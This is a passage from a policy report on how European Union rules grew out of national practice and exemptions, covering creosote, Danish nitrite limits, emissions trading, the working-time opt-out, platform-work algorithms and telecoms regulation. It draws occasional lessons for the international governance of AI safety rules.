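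The Dutch rule added little to the evidence on health, since the mouse study would have gone ahead anyway, but it showed that the limit was practical. Consultants found that most European producers could make the purer creosote, and that those who could not had never sold any to the Netherlands. By 2001 most industrial creosote in the EU already met the Dutch limit, so the common rule required little change from most firms.

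#### A new law on new evidence

In January 2001 the Netherlands asked to go further and ban creosoted wood wherever it would touch surface water or groundwater. Because this was a new law, it had to pass the stricter test of paragraph 5, which the Commission applied in *Commission Decision 2002/59/EC* (2002).

The Dutch government sent a recent study in which its national public health institute calculated how much of six harmful compounds would leach from newly laid bank protection. In the first few days, most would exceed the Dutch safety level for surface water by 18 to about 500 times. Water samples taken near recent bank works broadly supported the calculation. In July 2001 the Commission extended its deadline by six months, and the scientific committee then confirmed that the evidence gave cause for concern.

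The harder condition to meet was that the problem be specific to the Netherlands. The committee noted that creosote leaches wherever treated wood meets water. The problem was worse in the Netherlands because the country used so much treated timber along its waterways and its groundwater lies close to the surface. The Commission accepted this as specific enough. That interpretation eases the conflict within Article 114, because a problem that is worst in one country can justify a derogation there and still be a reason to change the rule for everyone.

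The committee also found that removing benzo-a-pyrene from creosote hardly reduces two other compounds that harm life in water, so a limit on benzo-a-pyrene alone was inadequate. The Commission had just written such a limit into the common rule without considering the Dutch findings. It approved the Dutch ban in January 2002 and declared that it would review the new directive. The European Commission's *Commission Decision 2002/884/EC* (2002) explains that the Dutch had to notify the same ban a second time because it now departed from a different directive. In June 2009 the Official Journal of the European Union (2009) still listed the restrictions on wood in contact with water as a Dutch exception.

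Chemicals law therefore keeps one rule for everybody at any given time, but leaves it open to challenge. Zeitlin and Rangoni (2021), in *United in Diversity*, call this a simplified form of experimentalist governance, suited to markets that need uniform rules when it is unclear what those rules should be. Revisions can be slow. In the creosote case, one Dutch limit became the common rule within a decade, but the next was still a national exception more than seven years after its approval.

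### Denmark's limits on nitrites

Nitrites protect cured meat against the bacteria that cause botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. They can also form nitrosamines, some of which cause cancer, so a limit can be too low as well as too high. Denmark allowed 60 milligrams per kilogram in most meat products, and the EU allowed 150. The Danish rule was a more informative test than the German or Dutch ones because people could have fallen ill if the limit had been too low.

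In October 1999, the Commission initially refused to let Denmark keep its limits. Denmark sued, and in March 2003 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal because the Commission had not taken proper account of its own scientific committee's doubts about the EU levels. The Court also ruled that a country may keep an existing law because it accepts less of a risk than others do, and need not show a problem peculiar to itself. France had argued in the PCP case that a country must show such a problem.

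After that, the Commission approved the Danish limits for short terms. *Commission Decision 2008/448/EC* (2008) lapsed after two years, and *Commission Decision 2010/561/EU* (2010) lapsed after five. Three-year approvals followed in 2015, 2018 and 2021. Denmark had to apply again with fresh evidence each time an approval expired, and in 2021 the Commission told it to collect data on whether the EU limits would protect Danes well enough.

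In November 2023, Denmark reported that it had recorded no botulism from meat since 1980 and none from any source since 2006. Inspectors had tested 302 samples between 2020 and 2022 and found none above the Danish limits. Imports of meat products had shown no sign of harm since 1994. In *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1225* (2024), the European Commission accepted that the limits had proved adequate for the products and production methods used in Denmark.

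Salt, acidity, storage temperature and hygiene also keep bacteria down, so a limit that is safe in Danish factories might not be safe for a sausage cured by another method in a hotter country. Botulism is so rare that a small country could record no cases for years even if its limit were slightly too low.

The EU was by then reconsidering its own limits. A Commission study in 2014 found that producers in most member states added less nitrite than the law allowed, and another in 2016 concluded that the limits could be lowered. The EU's food safety authority reassessed the health risks in 2017. In October 2023 *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/2108* lowered the limits, and the Commission named Denmark's experience among its reasons. It had not given the Dutch such credit when it tightened the creosote rule, or the Germans over PCP.

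Since 9 October 2025, producers have been allowed to add up to 80 milligrams of nitrite per kilogram to most meat products. This equals 120 milligrams of sodium nitrite, the unit the EU used before. The change closed a third of the gap between the EU limit and Denmark's stricter one. The Commission explained that the common limits had to suit a wide variety of traditional products, distribution chains and climates.

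Denmark may keep its lower limits until the EU matches them. The new approval has no fixed end date, so Denmark no longer has to go back to the Commission every few years with results. For fully and semi-preserved meats, however, Denmark had allowed 150 milligrams, more than the new EU maximum, so the Commission let that exception run only until October 2025. The EU's new limits on the nitrite left in finished products now apply in Denmark too.

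### Water: a common goal with many exemptions

Some environmental laws set only a common goal and leave each country to choose the measures. The Water Framework Directive of 2000 required good status for rivers, lakes, coastal waters and groundwater by 2015. For surface water, good status means low levels of listed pollutants, and plant and animal life that people have altered only slightly. National authorities write a plan for each river basin and revise it every six years. In *Experimentalist Governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) present the directive and its Common Implementation Strategy as a good illustration of their theory.

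Under that strategy, the heads of the national water administrations and the Commission run working groups on questions that the directive left vague. In these groups, officials, scientists, industry and environmental groups write non-binding guidance. One of the tasks did lead to law. Countries judged the health of their waters by different methods, so a river rated good in one country might have been rated mediocre in another. Experts compared the national scales on similar waters and adjusted the boundaries between ratings, and the Commission wrote the results into binding decisions. Governments that cannot yet agree on a safety rule for AI could likewise start by making their test results comparable.

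Water quality has improved much less than its measurement. Most of Europe's surface waters missed the 2015 deadline for good status and still fall short. The Water Framework Directive lets a government postpone the deadline, normally to 2027 at the latest, or set a lower goal where the full one is infeasible or disproportionately expensive. Governments have used these exemptions widely. They must explain each one in the river basin plan but, unlike under Article 114, do not need the Commission's approval first.

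Peer comparison shows which countries are behind, but it doesn't fund treatment plants or reduce farmers' use of fertiliser. The Court of Justice applied stronger pressure in 2015, in a case about deepening the river Weser in Germany. It ruled that authorities must normally refuse permission for a project that would worsen the status of a body of water. The ruling made the goal enforceable against new projects but did little about existing pollution.

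### Industrial emissions: who sets the range?

For large factories and power stations, the EU compares plants more than countries. In each industry, a technical working group gathers emissions data from existing plants and works out what the *best available techniques* (the cleanest methods that firms in the sector can afford) can achieve. The group includes officials from the member states, industry associations and environmental organisations, and a Commission bureau in Seville organises the work. The group reports a range of emissions for each pollutant. Governments vote on the conclusions in committee, and the Commission adopts them as a binding decision.

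These documents began as guidance that national authorities only had to take into account. Since the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, permits must normally keep a plant's emissions within the range. Comparisons of working practice therefore now become law each time a group revises its conclusions.

The process depends heavily on the regulated firms, which supply the data and employ many of the engineers who can interpret it. Environmental organisations can spare only a few people for long technical meetings. A plant that reports poor results helps shift the range toward a looser limit. Governments hold the votes, so industry's participation does not prove regulatory capture, but the firms have more influence here than in any of the Article 114 cases.

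A plant can also obtain a looser limit after the range is law. The national authority may grant a derogation if the plant's location, technical characteristics or local environment would make meeting the range cost far more than the environmental benefit is worth. The authority must give its reasons but does not need permission from Brussels. Even without a derogation, a permit could set its limit at the loosest end of the range, and most did.

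Lawmakers addressed both weaknesses in the 2024 revision. Authorities must now set the strictest limit a plant can achieve within the range, and use a common method to judge whether costs are disproportionate. They must also reassess derogations regularly. Existing plants have years to adjust, so it is too early to know whether permits in different countries will become more alike.

### Genetically modified crops: agreeing to differ

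Upper Austria's attempt to ban genetically modified crops shows how strict paragraph 5 can be. The Austrian province, where many farms are small or organic, sought the ban in 2003. The EU's food safety authority found no new scientific evidence in the request and nothing to show that the province's environment was unusual. The Commission refused the request, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2007.

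The dispute continued because several governments objected to these crops for reasons that no safety study could settle. In 2015 lawmakers stopped trying to impose a common policy on cultivation. A government may now have its territory left out of an EU authorisation, or ban an authorised crop afterwards, on grounds such as land use, farm policy or the effect on rural incomes. More than half of the member states used this right within a year.

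The EU rule that lets governments ban the growing of genetically modified crops is an opt-out in the strict sense, with no duty to test or report. A government's grounds for a ban must not conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk, so the ban does not rest on a safety claim that others could check. Some countries grow the crops and others forbid them, as in an experiment, but the law has no step for comparing the results and revising the rule.

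According to Zeitlin and Rangoni, opt-outs tend to last when countries want different things and some care much more than others, when the choice is yes or no, and when the countries depend on each other enough to want a common policy but not so much that one country's absence hurts the rest. Cultivation fits this description well, because a field of maize in Spain makes little difference to a farmer in Austria. Frontier AI fits it badly because people in other countries can use a model almost as soon as its developer releases it, so a government that opts out of a safety rule exposes its neighbours too.

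### Emissions trading: two national pilots and one European one

Under emissions trading, a government caps total emissions and issues permits up to that amount. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to firms that can't. Denmark applied emissions trading to its large power producers from 2001. Britain opened a voluntary scheme in 2002, in which the government paid companies to accept cuts.

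The EU had little chance to learn from the results of the Danish and British emissions trading schemes before designing its own, which began in 2005, although the earlier schemes look like pilots for it. The Commission proposed the EU scheme in October 2001, when the Danish scheme was in its first year and the British one had not yet opened. Lawmakers adopted it in 2003 and made it compulsory, unlike the British scheme, which was voluntary. The national schemes gave officials and traders practice, and British firms received a temporary exemption from the EU scheme so they could finish the British one. The EU relied more on the American trade in sulphur dioxide permits, which had run since the 1990s, for evidence that such a market could work.

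The more useful pilot was the EU scheme's own first period, from 2005 to 2007. Each government wrote a national plan that set how many permits its firms would receive, nearly all of them free. Governments had poor data and relied on forecasts that firms had reason to inflate. Each also feared handicapping its own industry if others were generous. The first verified emissions figures, published in 2006, showed that firms held more permits than they needed. The price fell sharply, and by 2007 it was close to zero because firms could not carry these permits over into the next period. Meanwhile, power companies had charged customers for the market value of permits they had received for free.

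For the second period the Commission cut the permit totals in the national plans. Several governments sued, and in 2009 an EU court annulled the cuts for Poland and Estonia because the Commission had no power to substitute its own figures for theirs. By then lawmakers had agreed to abolish the national plans. From 2013 one cap covered the whole EU, and power companies generally had to buy their permits at auction.

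The first period had a fixed end, so its surplus permits did not affect the second. Its faults also showed up in a public price and in audited emissions, which are easier to interpret than anything most safety rules produce. Governments that had issued too many permits could hardly defend their plans once everyone could see the price.

### Which rules became common

| Case | First national rule | Common rule | Outcome |
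|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | Germany, 1989 | 1999 | Consolidated after nine and a half years; five countries could keep looser rules until the end of 2008 |
| Creosote, 50 ppm limit | Netherlands, 1992 | 2001 | Consolidated after nine and a half years |
| Creosoted wood touching water | Netherlands, approved in 2002 | None by 2009 | Diverged |
| Nitrites in meat | Denmark, by 1999 | 2023 | Partly consolidated after at least 24 years; Denmark remains stricter |
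| Water status | None; the EU set the goal in 2000 | Common goal and measures | Measurement consolidated, results diverged |
| Industrial emissions | National permit practice | Binding ranges since the 2010 directive | Consolidated, with strong industry influence and looser permits in practice |
| Genetically modified crops | Upper Austria, refused in 2003 | Opt-out, 2015 | Diverged permanently |
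| Emissions trading | Denmark, 2001 | 2005, with a single cap from 2013 | Consolidated after firms captured much of the first allocation |

The national allocation plans are the clearest case of capture, because firms gained at the expense of both the climate goal and their customers. The evidence on industrial emissions is more mixed, and the PCP and creosote rules ended up stricter than their industries had been used to. The stricter national rules that became common had usually become cheap to follow beforehand, because producers had left the market or already met the limit.

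## What did open coordination and opt-outs achieve in European social policy?

National governments have been much less willing to let the EU legislate on jobs and welfare than on chemicals or power lines, because pensions, benefits and job schemes take up much of their budgets and can decide elections. From 1997 they instead agreed on goals, reported what they were doing and reviewed each other's reports, but nobody could force a country to change. These comparisons improved Europe's statistics and changed how ministries talked about unemployment and poverty, but did not produce a binding rule.

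The EU has some binding social laws. Britain won an exception to the EU's limit on working hours in 1993, and more than a dozen other countries later adopted it without anyone showing that it was safe. Spain passed a law in 2021 on the algorithms that manage delivery riders, and the EU adopted a counterpart within three and a half years.

### Comparison without law

The EU calls this procedure the *Open Method of Coordination*. It grew out of the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, which governments signed when about one in ten workers in the EU had no job. Each year the Council adopted guidelines for employment policy. Each government then wrote a national action plan, which the Commission and officials from the other countries examined. The Council could vote by qualified majority to send a country a recommendation, but a government that ignored it faced no fine or court case.

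Under one early guideline, governments were expected to offer every unemployed young person a job, training or similar help within six months, and every unemployed adult within twelve. Governments chose how to do this. The Council could be blunt in its recommendations, and several times told Sweden to cut taxes on labour, although Sweden already had one of the highest employment rates in the EU.

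In March 2000 the EU's leaders met in Lisbon, named the method and extended it to other fields. According to Sabel and Zeitlin, the leaders defined it as guidelines with timetables, indicators for comparing countries with the best in the world, national targets and measures, and periodic reviews to help governments learn from each other. The leaders also set a target that 70 per cent of people of working age should have a job by 2010.

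For poverty and social exclusion, governments accepted a looser version. They agreed on common objectives at the end of 2000 and wrote plans every two years, but the Council could not send recommendations. In 2001 they settled on 18 indicators, such as the share of people living on less than 60 per cent of their country's median income.

The method therefore had all four steps of the experimental cycle but no penalty default, so a government that reported nothing useful or learned nothing from its neighbours could carry on as before.

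### What the evaluations found

Zeitlin gave one of the fuller defences of open coordination in 2005, drawing on a collection of national studies he had edited with Philippe Pochet. He found that ideas from the EU process, such as helping people into work early instead of only paying them benefits, had entered national debates. Ministries that had rarely worked together now had to write a joint plan, and several governments improved their statistics or consulted charities and local authorities more. But he found few cases in which the process had led a government to copy a specific policy from another country.

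Critics saw the same plans as reports written for Brussels. Often a few officials in one ministry wrote the plan by listing existing programmes under the EU's headings, while parliaments and newspapers hardly noticed. Britain's New Deal for unemployed young people shows how hard it is to tell which reading is right. It began in 1998 and offered help after six months without work, in line with the EU guideline, and the government reported it in its first national plan. But the Labour Party had promised the scheme before the guideline existed.

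Monitoring can also undermine the learning it should support. In *Learning in the European Union*, Radaelli and Dunlop find in Sabel's early work the concern that people who know they are being checked may stop trying new things and just go through the motions. Sabel and Zeitlin recount that governments were reluctant to report bad practice in workplace safety because the Commission might use the information against them in court. Open coordination removed that danger, but governments still disliked looking bad. In 2001 the Commission's draft report on the first poverty plans grouped countries by the quality of their plans, and ministers had the groups removed from the final version.

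By then the EU was also losing confidence that the method would help it reach its targets. In 2004 an expert group led by Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, reported that open coordination had fallen far short of expectations. The next year governments merged the separate employment plans into broader national reform programmes, and since 2011 they have discussed jobs and poverty mainly as part of the EU's annual review of national budgets and economic policy.

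The employment rate in the countries that now had to meet the Lisbon target rose from about 62 per cent in 2000 to almost 66 per cent in 2008. The financial crisis then pushed it down to about 64 per cent by 2010. Only Austria, Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden were above 70 per cent that year, and the last three had already been above it when the leaders set the target.

The poverty target was missed by a wider margin. In 2010 the leaders promised that by 2020 at least 20 million fewer people would be at risk of poverty or social exclusion than in 2008. Governments could choose their own national targets, which together came to well under 20 million. The number of people at risk rose after the crisis, to more than 120 million in 2012, and by 2019 it was below the 2008 figure, but by much less than 20 million. In 2021 the leaders adopted a smaller goal of 15 million for 2030. The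 theory recommends revising goals after experience, but nothing suggests that the leaders had learned from comparing national plans that 15 million was a better number.

Employment might have been lower without coordination, so missing a target does not prove that coordination had no effect. Nobody can check, because every member state joined at the same time and no similar group of countries stayed outside. The defenders have good evidence that procedures and vocabulary changed, but a weaker case that policy did, because governments mostly took up advice that suited their existing plans. Countries that wanted to start comparing AI safety practices could copy the indicators and peer review fairly easily, but they would need something stronger to change the practice of a government that disagreed.

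### The working-time opt-out

The Working Time Directive of November 1993 limits the working week to an average of 48 hours, including overtime. The Commission had proposed it as a health and safety law, which ministers could adopt by qualified majority, so Britain's Conservative government had no veto. The government negotiated an exception, abstained in the final vote and challenged the directive in court. It lost on all but a minor point in 1996.

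Under the exception, a country need not apply the 48-hour limit to workers who individually agree to work longer. Employers may not punish workers who refuse, and they must keep a current record of those who have agreed and show it to the authorities on request. The Council had to re-examine the exception by November 2003, using an appraisal by the Commission, and decide what to do about it.

Letting British workers opt out of the Working Time Directive's limit on weekly hours could have been a sensible test of a looser derogation, with employers keeping records and other countries studying the results. But Britain applied the directive only from October 1998, and a year later it stopped requiring employers to record the hours of workers who had opted out. When the Commission appraised the opt-out, it had no reliable figures on how long these people worked or on how those hours affected their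 health. It did find that employers often gave new recruits the opt-out form together with the contract, which made it doubtful that workers were choosing freely.

Other countries then took up the opt-out because of court rulings, not because of Britain's results. In 2000 and 2003 the Court of Justice ruled that all the time a doctor spends on call at a hospital counts as working time, even if the doctor is asleep for part of it. The rulings put many hospitals over the limit, and they would have needed thousands more doctors to comply. France, Germany, Spain and others allowed medical staff to opt out instead. Britain was the only country using the opt-out in 2000. By 2010 sixteen countries used it, eleven of them only for particular sectors or jobs, mostly ones with a lot of on-call time.

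The Commission proposed a revision in 2004. The European Parliament wanted to abolish the opt-out, and ministers could not agree among themselves for almost four years. In June 2008 they agreed to keep the opt-out with a cap of 60 hours for most workers, as part of a package in which Britain dropped its resistance to equal treatment for temporary agency staff. Parliament voted that December to end the opt-out within three years. Negotiators for Parliament and the ministers gave up in April 2009, and talks between European employers and unions failed in 2012.

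The opt-out is therefore still in force. Britain kept it in its own law after leaving the EU in 2020. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia and Malta allow it in every sector, and about a dozen other countries allow it for certain jobs.

#### Why it gained defenders instead of evidence

An exemption starts to help some people at once. British firms arranged their shifts around the longer working week that the opt-out allowed, and hospital managers in other countries came to depend on it. They knew what they would lose if it were abolished. The harm from keeping it fell on tired workers and their patients or customers, who could seldom trace an accident to a colleague's long hours. The records that might have shown the connection did not exist. When countries reported to the Commission in 2010, most of those that allowed the opt-out still did not monitor the hours of the workers who used it.

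The review clause made things worse because the opt-out continued if the Council failed to decide, so the opt-out's supporters needed only enough votes to block a change. Radaelli and Dunlop describe a strict version of this problem, which the political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the *joint-decision trap*. In this trap, governments that have made a common rule unanimously can no longer act alone, and any one of them can stop the others from improving it. Changing the working-time rules did not require unanimity, but a blocking minority could still prevent it.

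Denmark's permits for its nitrite limits expire, whereas the working-time opt-out had a review date but no expiry date. If the opt-out had lapsed in 2003 unless the Council renewed it, Britain would have had a strong reason to make employers record working hours. An AI exemption with only a review date would repeat this mistake.

### National laws on algorithms that manage people

About 43 million people in the EU do platform work, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). They get paid work, such as delivering meals or driving passengers, through an app. Software assigns their tasks, sets their pay, rates them and may shut them out of the app. The companies usually treat them as self-employed, so they have no minimum wage or sick pay. This is the social-policy case closest to AI, because governments were trying to regulate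 automated decisions that only the companies could fully see.

National courts acted first. In September 2020 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that riders for the delivery company Glovo were employees. At the end of that year a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's algorithm discriminated unlawfully because it gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. In 2021 Italy's data-protection authority fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary €2.6 million, partly over how it used algorithms to manage riders.

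Winning in court often didn't settle platform workers' employment status. *Курьеры и таксисты платформ* (2026), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reports a legal analysis which found that most disputes over this status in Europe ended with the worker classed as an employee. The platforms then changed how they organised the work.

Spain turned its ruling into law in May 2021, after the government reached an agreement with unions and employers. The rider law presumes that delivery workers are employees if a platform manages them through an algorithm. It also requires every company with elected worker representatives, in any sector, to tell them the parameters and rules of any algorithm or AI system that affects working conditions, hiring or dismissal.

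France and Greece kept platform workers self-employed and tried to improve their conditions (Guinea, Sisto and du Roy, *Regulating the Working Conditions of Platform Work*). In 2023, Belgium introduced its own presumption of employment, which companies can rebut (Parekh and Bell, *EU Platform Work Directive*).

In response to Spain's presumption of employment, Deliveroo left the country in 2021 and Uber Eats moved to subcontractors. Glovo kept most of its riders self-employed until it announced a change at the end of 2024. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines. They also cite a survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, so the French approach had problems too. But nobody had planned a comparison of the French and Spanish rules, with the same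 measurements taken in both countries before and after the rules took effect.

### What the EU made binding

The Commission proposed an EU law on platform work in December 2021. Under the draft, a platform that met two of five criteria, such as setting the level of pay, would count as an employer unless it proved otherwise. Governments fought over the criteria for more than two years, then dropped them. No government voted against the final law in October 2024, and only Germany abstained.

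The European Union's Platform Work Directive is much more specific about algorithms than about who counts as an employee.

| Subject | Binding in every country | Left to national law |
|---|---|---|
| Information about algorithms | Platforms must tell workers and their representatives the main parameters and how much weight each has | More specific rules on the use of workers' data |
| Suspension and dismissal | A human must decide and give written reasons, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks | Ordinary dismissal procedures |
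| Employment status | Where the facts indicate direction and control, the platform must prove that the worker is not an employee | What counts as direction, control and employment, and whether the presumption extends to tax and social security |
| Subcontractors | People who work through an intermediary must have the same level of protection | How to guarantee it, for example by making the platform jointly liable |
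| Penalties | Breaches of the algorithm rules that concern personal data can bring fines up to the maximum in EU data-protection law | Penalties for other breaches |

Platforms may not use these systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether someone will join a union. At least every two years, they must evaluate how automated decisions affect people, with worker representatives taking part. The representatives may bring in an expert to help them understand a new system, and platforms with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert.

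Most of the rules on algorithms also protect people who really are self-employed. This probably made agreement easier, because governments could require platforms to explain their software without settling who is an employee, which national welfare systems decide differently. Countries might likewise agree more easily on a common AI rule if it avoided concepts that each already defines in its own way.

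Spain deserves only part of the credit for the directive. The Commission had begun consulting European unions and employers in February 2021, three months before the rider law, and courts in several countries had raised the same problems. The EU rules on algorithms cover fewer companies than Spain's but require more of each one. Spain gave negotiators a working legal text more than a proven result, since they had little evidence on whether Spanish worker representatives could do much with the information companies gave them. Spain's experience with subcontractors was more informative, and the directive has an article on subcontractors.

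The EU Platform Work Directive sets only minimum protection, and Spain already plans to exceed it. In August 2026 Spain was consulting on a bill to extend its protections from riders to platform workers generally, according to Garcia's *Public consultation on the transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

### Four countries out of 27

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, adds that about ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the requirements. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft the day before the deadline.

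Meeting the deadline did not always mean a quick change for workers. Lithuania's parliament passed its law on 1 December, and 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports that the changes start in January. Before Estonia's law passed, the platforms Bolt and Wolt told Деловые ведомости (*Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt*, 2026) that they expected no serious changes to how they worked.

Germany is late partly because it is considering a stricter rule. The government is considering whether to make platforms employ their workers directly, which would ban subcontracting (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) argues that such a ban would help in German food delivery. If Germany passes it, the ban would also be a useful test for the rest of the EU.

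Delay matters more here than for most directives because nobody can rely on an unimplemented directive against a private company. A rider in one of the other 23 countries therefore can't simply use the new presumption against a platform. Philipp Dunkel argues in Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) that this lets every government veto a directive after the vote by doing nothing.

The veto is temporary, and a government risks little by using it. The Commission normally begins with a letter that gives the government two months to reply, and any fine may come years later. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in transposing a directive on whistle-blowers, which had been due in 2021. Sabel and Zeitlin describe a similar backlog in workplace safety. In mid-1994 only one country had transposed all the directives, but compliance reached 95 per cent by 1999,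 after 30 formal warnings and four court rulings. Even then the Commission did not have the staff to check whether employers followed the rules.

Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some governments may also use the new law to weaken old ones, although the directive says that it is not a valid reason for reducing existing protection.

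The directive provides for learning from the remaining national differences. Platforms must regularly tell the authorities how many people work for them and on what terms, and national authorities must exchange good practices. By December 2029 the Commission must review the law, looking especially at subcontracting and at whether the presumption of employment works. The working-time review had no comparable data. But if most countries transpose the directive a year or two late, the Commission will have little to compare by 2029.

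The rules have started to spread beyond Europe. In 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted a convention on platform work, and Spain wants its new law to comply with both the convention and the directive.

The rules on algorithmic management are the clearest consolidation in European social policy, although most of them so far exist only in the EU text. Rules on employment status have diverged because the directive leaves the definition to each country. Open coordination produced common indicators but no binding rule, and employment and poverty rates stayed far apart. Government departments steered it and reported on their own performance, so it was not captured by industry. The working-time opt-out comes closer to capture, because employers kept a right that they had never had to justify with evidence, and several of the governments defending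 it were also responsible for the hospitals that used it.

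## How did European telecom regulation get from national practice to common rules?

Telecoms, unlike employment policy, had an authority that could overrule national decisions. Since 2003, national telecoms regulators have had to send their main draft decisions to the Commission and to the regulators of the other member states, and the Commission can veto some of these drafts. This has brought national practices closer together, often slowly. Governments have twice refused to hand the work to a central regulator and are now considering a third attempt to centralise it.

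### Opening the monopolies

In the early 1980s most Europeans could buy a phone line only from a state monopoly. Britain licensed a competitor in 1982 and set up a regulator in 1984. The European Commission wanted every country to open its market. In most fields it can only propose laws, but the treaty lets it issue directives on its own to governments that give companies special rights. It began using this power for telecoms in 1988. France challenged the power in court and lost on the main point in 1991. Most member states had to allow full competition by January 1998.

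This helped new phone companies little while the former monopoly, the *incumbent*, owned the only wires into people's homes. In 2002 lawmakers therefore agreed on a common framework, which applied from July 2003. Every country needed a regulator independent of the phone companies, and all regulators had to follow the same steps to decide when an incumbent must share its network.

The regulator first defines a market, such as wholesale access to broadband lines. It then examines whether any company has *significant market power*, the ability to act largely without regard to competitors and customers. If one does, the regulator must impose at least one *remedy*. It can make the company publish its terms, treat rivals like its own retail business, open its network or keep to a price cap. If no company has such power, the regulator must withdraw any remedies already in place.

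The Commission recommends which markets to examine. A regulator may add another if it shows that barriers to entry are high and lasting, that competition is not developing, and that ordinary competition law would not be enough. Sabel and Zeitlin see such rules as typical of the EU, because officials treat them as binding but may depart from them for good reasons. The Commission's list shrank from 18 markets in 2003 to seven in 2007, four in 2014 and two in 2020, as competition spread.

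### The Article 7 procedure

The duty to send drafts abroad is named after Article 7 of the main 2002 directive. After consulting domestic firms, a regulator sends its draft and its reasons to the Commission and the other regulators, who have a month to comment. The regulator must take "utmost account" of their comments, and the procedure usually ends there.

If the Commission has serious doubts about the market definition or the finding on market power, it can suspend the draft for two more months and then order the regulator to withdraw it. The Commission must explain why and propose changes. The 2002 rules gave it no veto over remedies.

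The Commission has rarely used its veto, and has used it against both too little regulation and too much. In February 2004 it rejected the Finnish regulator's conclusion that the incumbent, TeliaSonera, lacked significant market power in international calls. That October it rejected the regulator's finding that TeliaSonera had such power in wholesale access to mobile networks. In both cases the Commission objected mainly to the evidence, so the regulator could try again with a better analysis.

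Governments could copy the first part of this procedure for AI without giving up any sovereignty. A country planning a testing rule would send the draft and its evidence to the other governments and answer their comments before the rule took effect. The veto would be harder to copy because it depends on a Commission and a court that governments already obey.

#### The gap on remedies

Regulators who agreed that a company was too powerful could still treat it very differently. For example, when a customer of one network calls a customer of another, the first network pays the second a fee to complete the call. Each network is the only way to reach its own customers, so it can overcharge. Regulators across the EU capped this fee, but they calculated it differently, and it was several times higher in some countries than in others.

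In 2009 the Commission recommended one method, which counted only the extra cost of handling calls from other networks. Britain and France adopted it. Germany's regulator kept its own method for years despite the Commission's objections, and in 2011 a Dutch court overturned the Dutch regulator's decision to switch. Lawmakers settled the dispute in the 2018 telecoms code by telling the Commission to set one cap for the whole EU, which applied from July 2021. Consolidation took twelve years from the recommendation and required legislation as well as persuasion.

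### Why Europe has no central telecoms regulator

National regulators formed their own association in 1997, and in 2002 the Commission set up a European Regulators Group to advise it. In November 2007 the Commission proposed replacing the advisory group with a European authority that would have its own staff, and also asked for a veto over remedies.

Governments, the European Parliament and national regulators opposed the plan. The regulators expected to lose influence to a body close to the Commission. Governments objected to a new layer of bureaucracy and to losing control over a sector in which some, including France and Germany, still owned large stakes in their incumbent operators.

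In November 2009 lawmakers instead created the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC). The heads of the national regulators sit on its board, and a small office in Riga supports them. BEREC writes opinions and guidelines that regulators must take into account, but it cannot decide a case. The Commission gained the right to suspend a national regulator's draft remedy for three months and recommend changes, which the regulator could refuse if it gave reasons.

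The Commission tried again in 2016, proposing to make BEREC a full EU agency. In 2018 lawmakers made only the support office an agency and left BEREC as a network. They gave the Commission a veto over two special kinds of remedy, but only where BEREC shared the Commission's doubts. Governments evidently objected much less to supervision by other countries' regulators than to supervision by the Commission.

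### Why telecoms turned out more hierarchical than electricity

Sabel and Zeitlin grouped telecoms and electricity together as privatised networks under a federation of regulators, but Rangoni and Mathieu's *Uncertainty and Hierarchy in the EU Multi-Level Administrative System* found clear differences between the two sectors from the late 1990s onward. In telecoms, the Commission steered the national regulators from above, and companies and users never had a privileged role in decisions. In electricity, the Commission stayed in the background, while national regulators did most of the regulatory work and coordinated their approaches through a regulatory network and the Florence Forum.

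Rangoni and Mathieu judged that power was spread about equally in the two sectors, so they attributed the difference to uncertainty about the solution, the other condition for experimentalist governance. *Balancing experimentalist and hierarchical governance in European Union electricity and telecommunications regulation* (Mathieu and Rangoni, 2019) adds a second cause, the combination of the actors' preferences. A government's power to block a solution matters little if the government also wants that solution.

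The early history fits the argument about uncertainty. By 2002 telecom regulators had a fairly standard way to make an incumbent share its lines, which was their main problem. They could take the test for market power from competition law and the pricing methods from Britain and the United States. In 1998 nobody had a comparable method for pricing electricity that crossed several countries' grids.

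Uncertainty explains less about later telecom regulation. From about 2005 regulators did not know whether companies would build fibre networks if they had to share them, but the Commission still insisted on its approach. Uncertainty is also hard to measure separately from behaviour, since officials who impose a rule usually sound sure of it. The history of the Commission's powers may matter as much as uncertainty. The Commission had been able to open telecoms by its own directives since 1988, and the 2002 framework added a veto, whereas in electricity it began by convening meetings. The comparison is discouraging for AI, because telecoms reached common rules more quickly and firmly than electricity and had the stronger central authority.

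### Germany's regulatory holiday

In 2005 Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent, announced that it would spend about €3 billion on a faster broadband network in 50 cities. It would run fibre to the street cabinets and use the old copper wires for the last stretch. The company wanted an assurance that it would not have to share the network with rivals at regulated prices. The government, which still controlled more than a third of the company's shares, promised in its coalition agreement that November to help.

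The resulting law, which took effect in February 2007, exempted "new markets" from regulation unless the lack of regulation would hold back competition in the long run. A market counted as new if its products differed significantly from existing ones, for example in performance or price, and did not simply replace them. Critics called the exemption a *regulatory holiday*.

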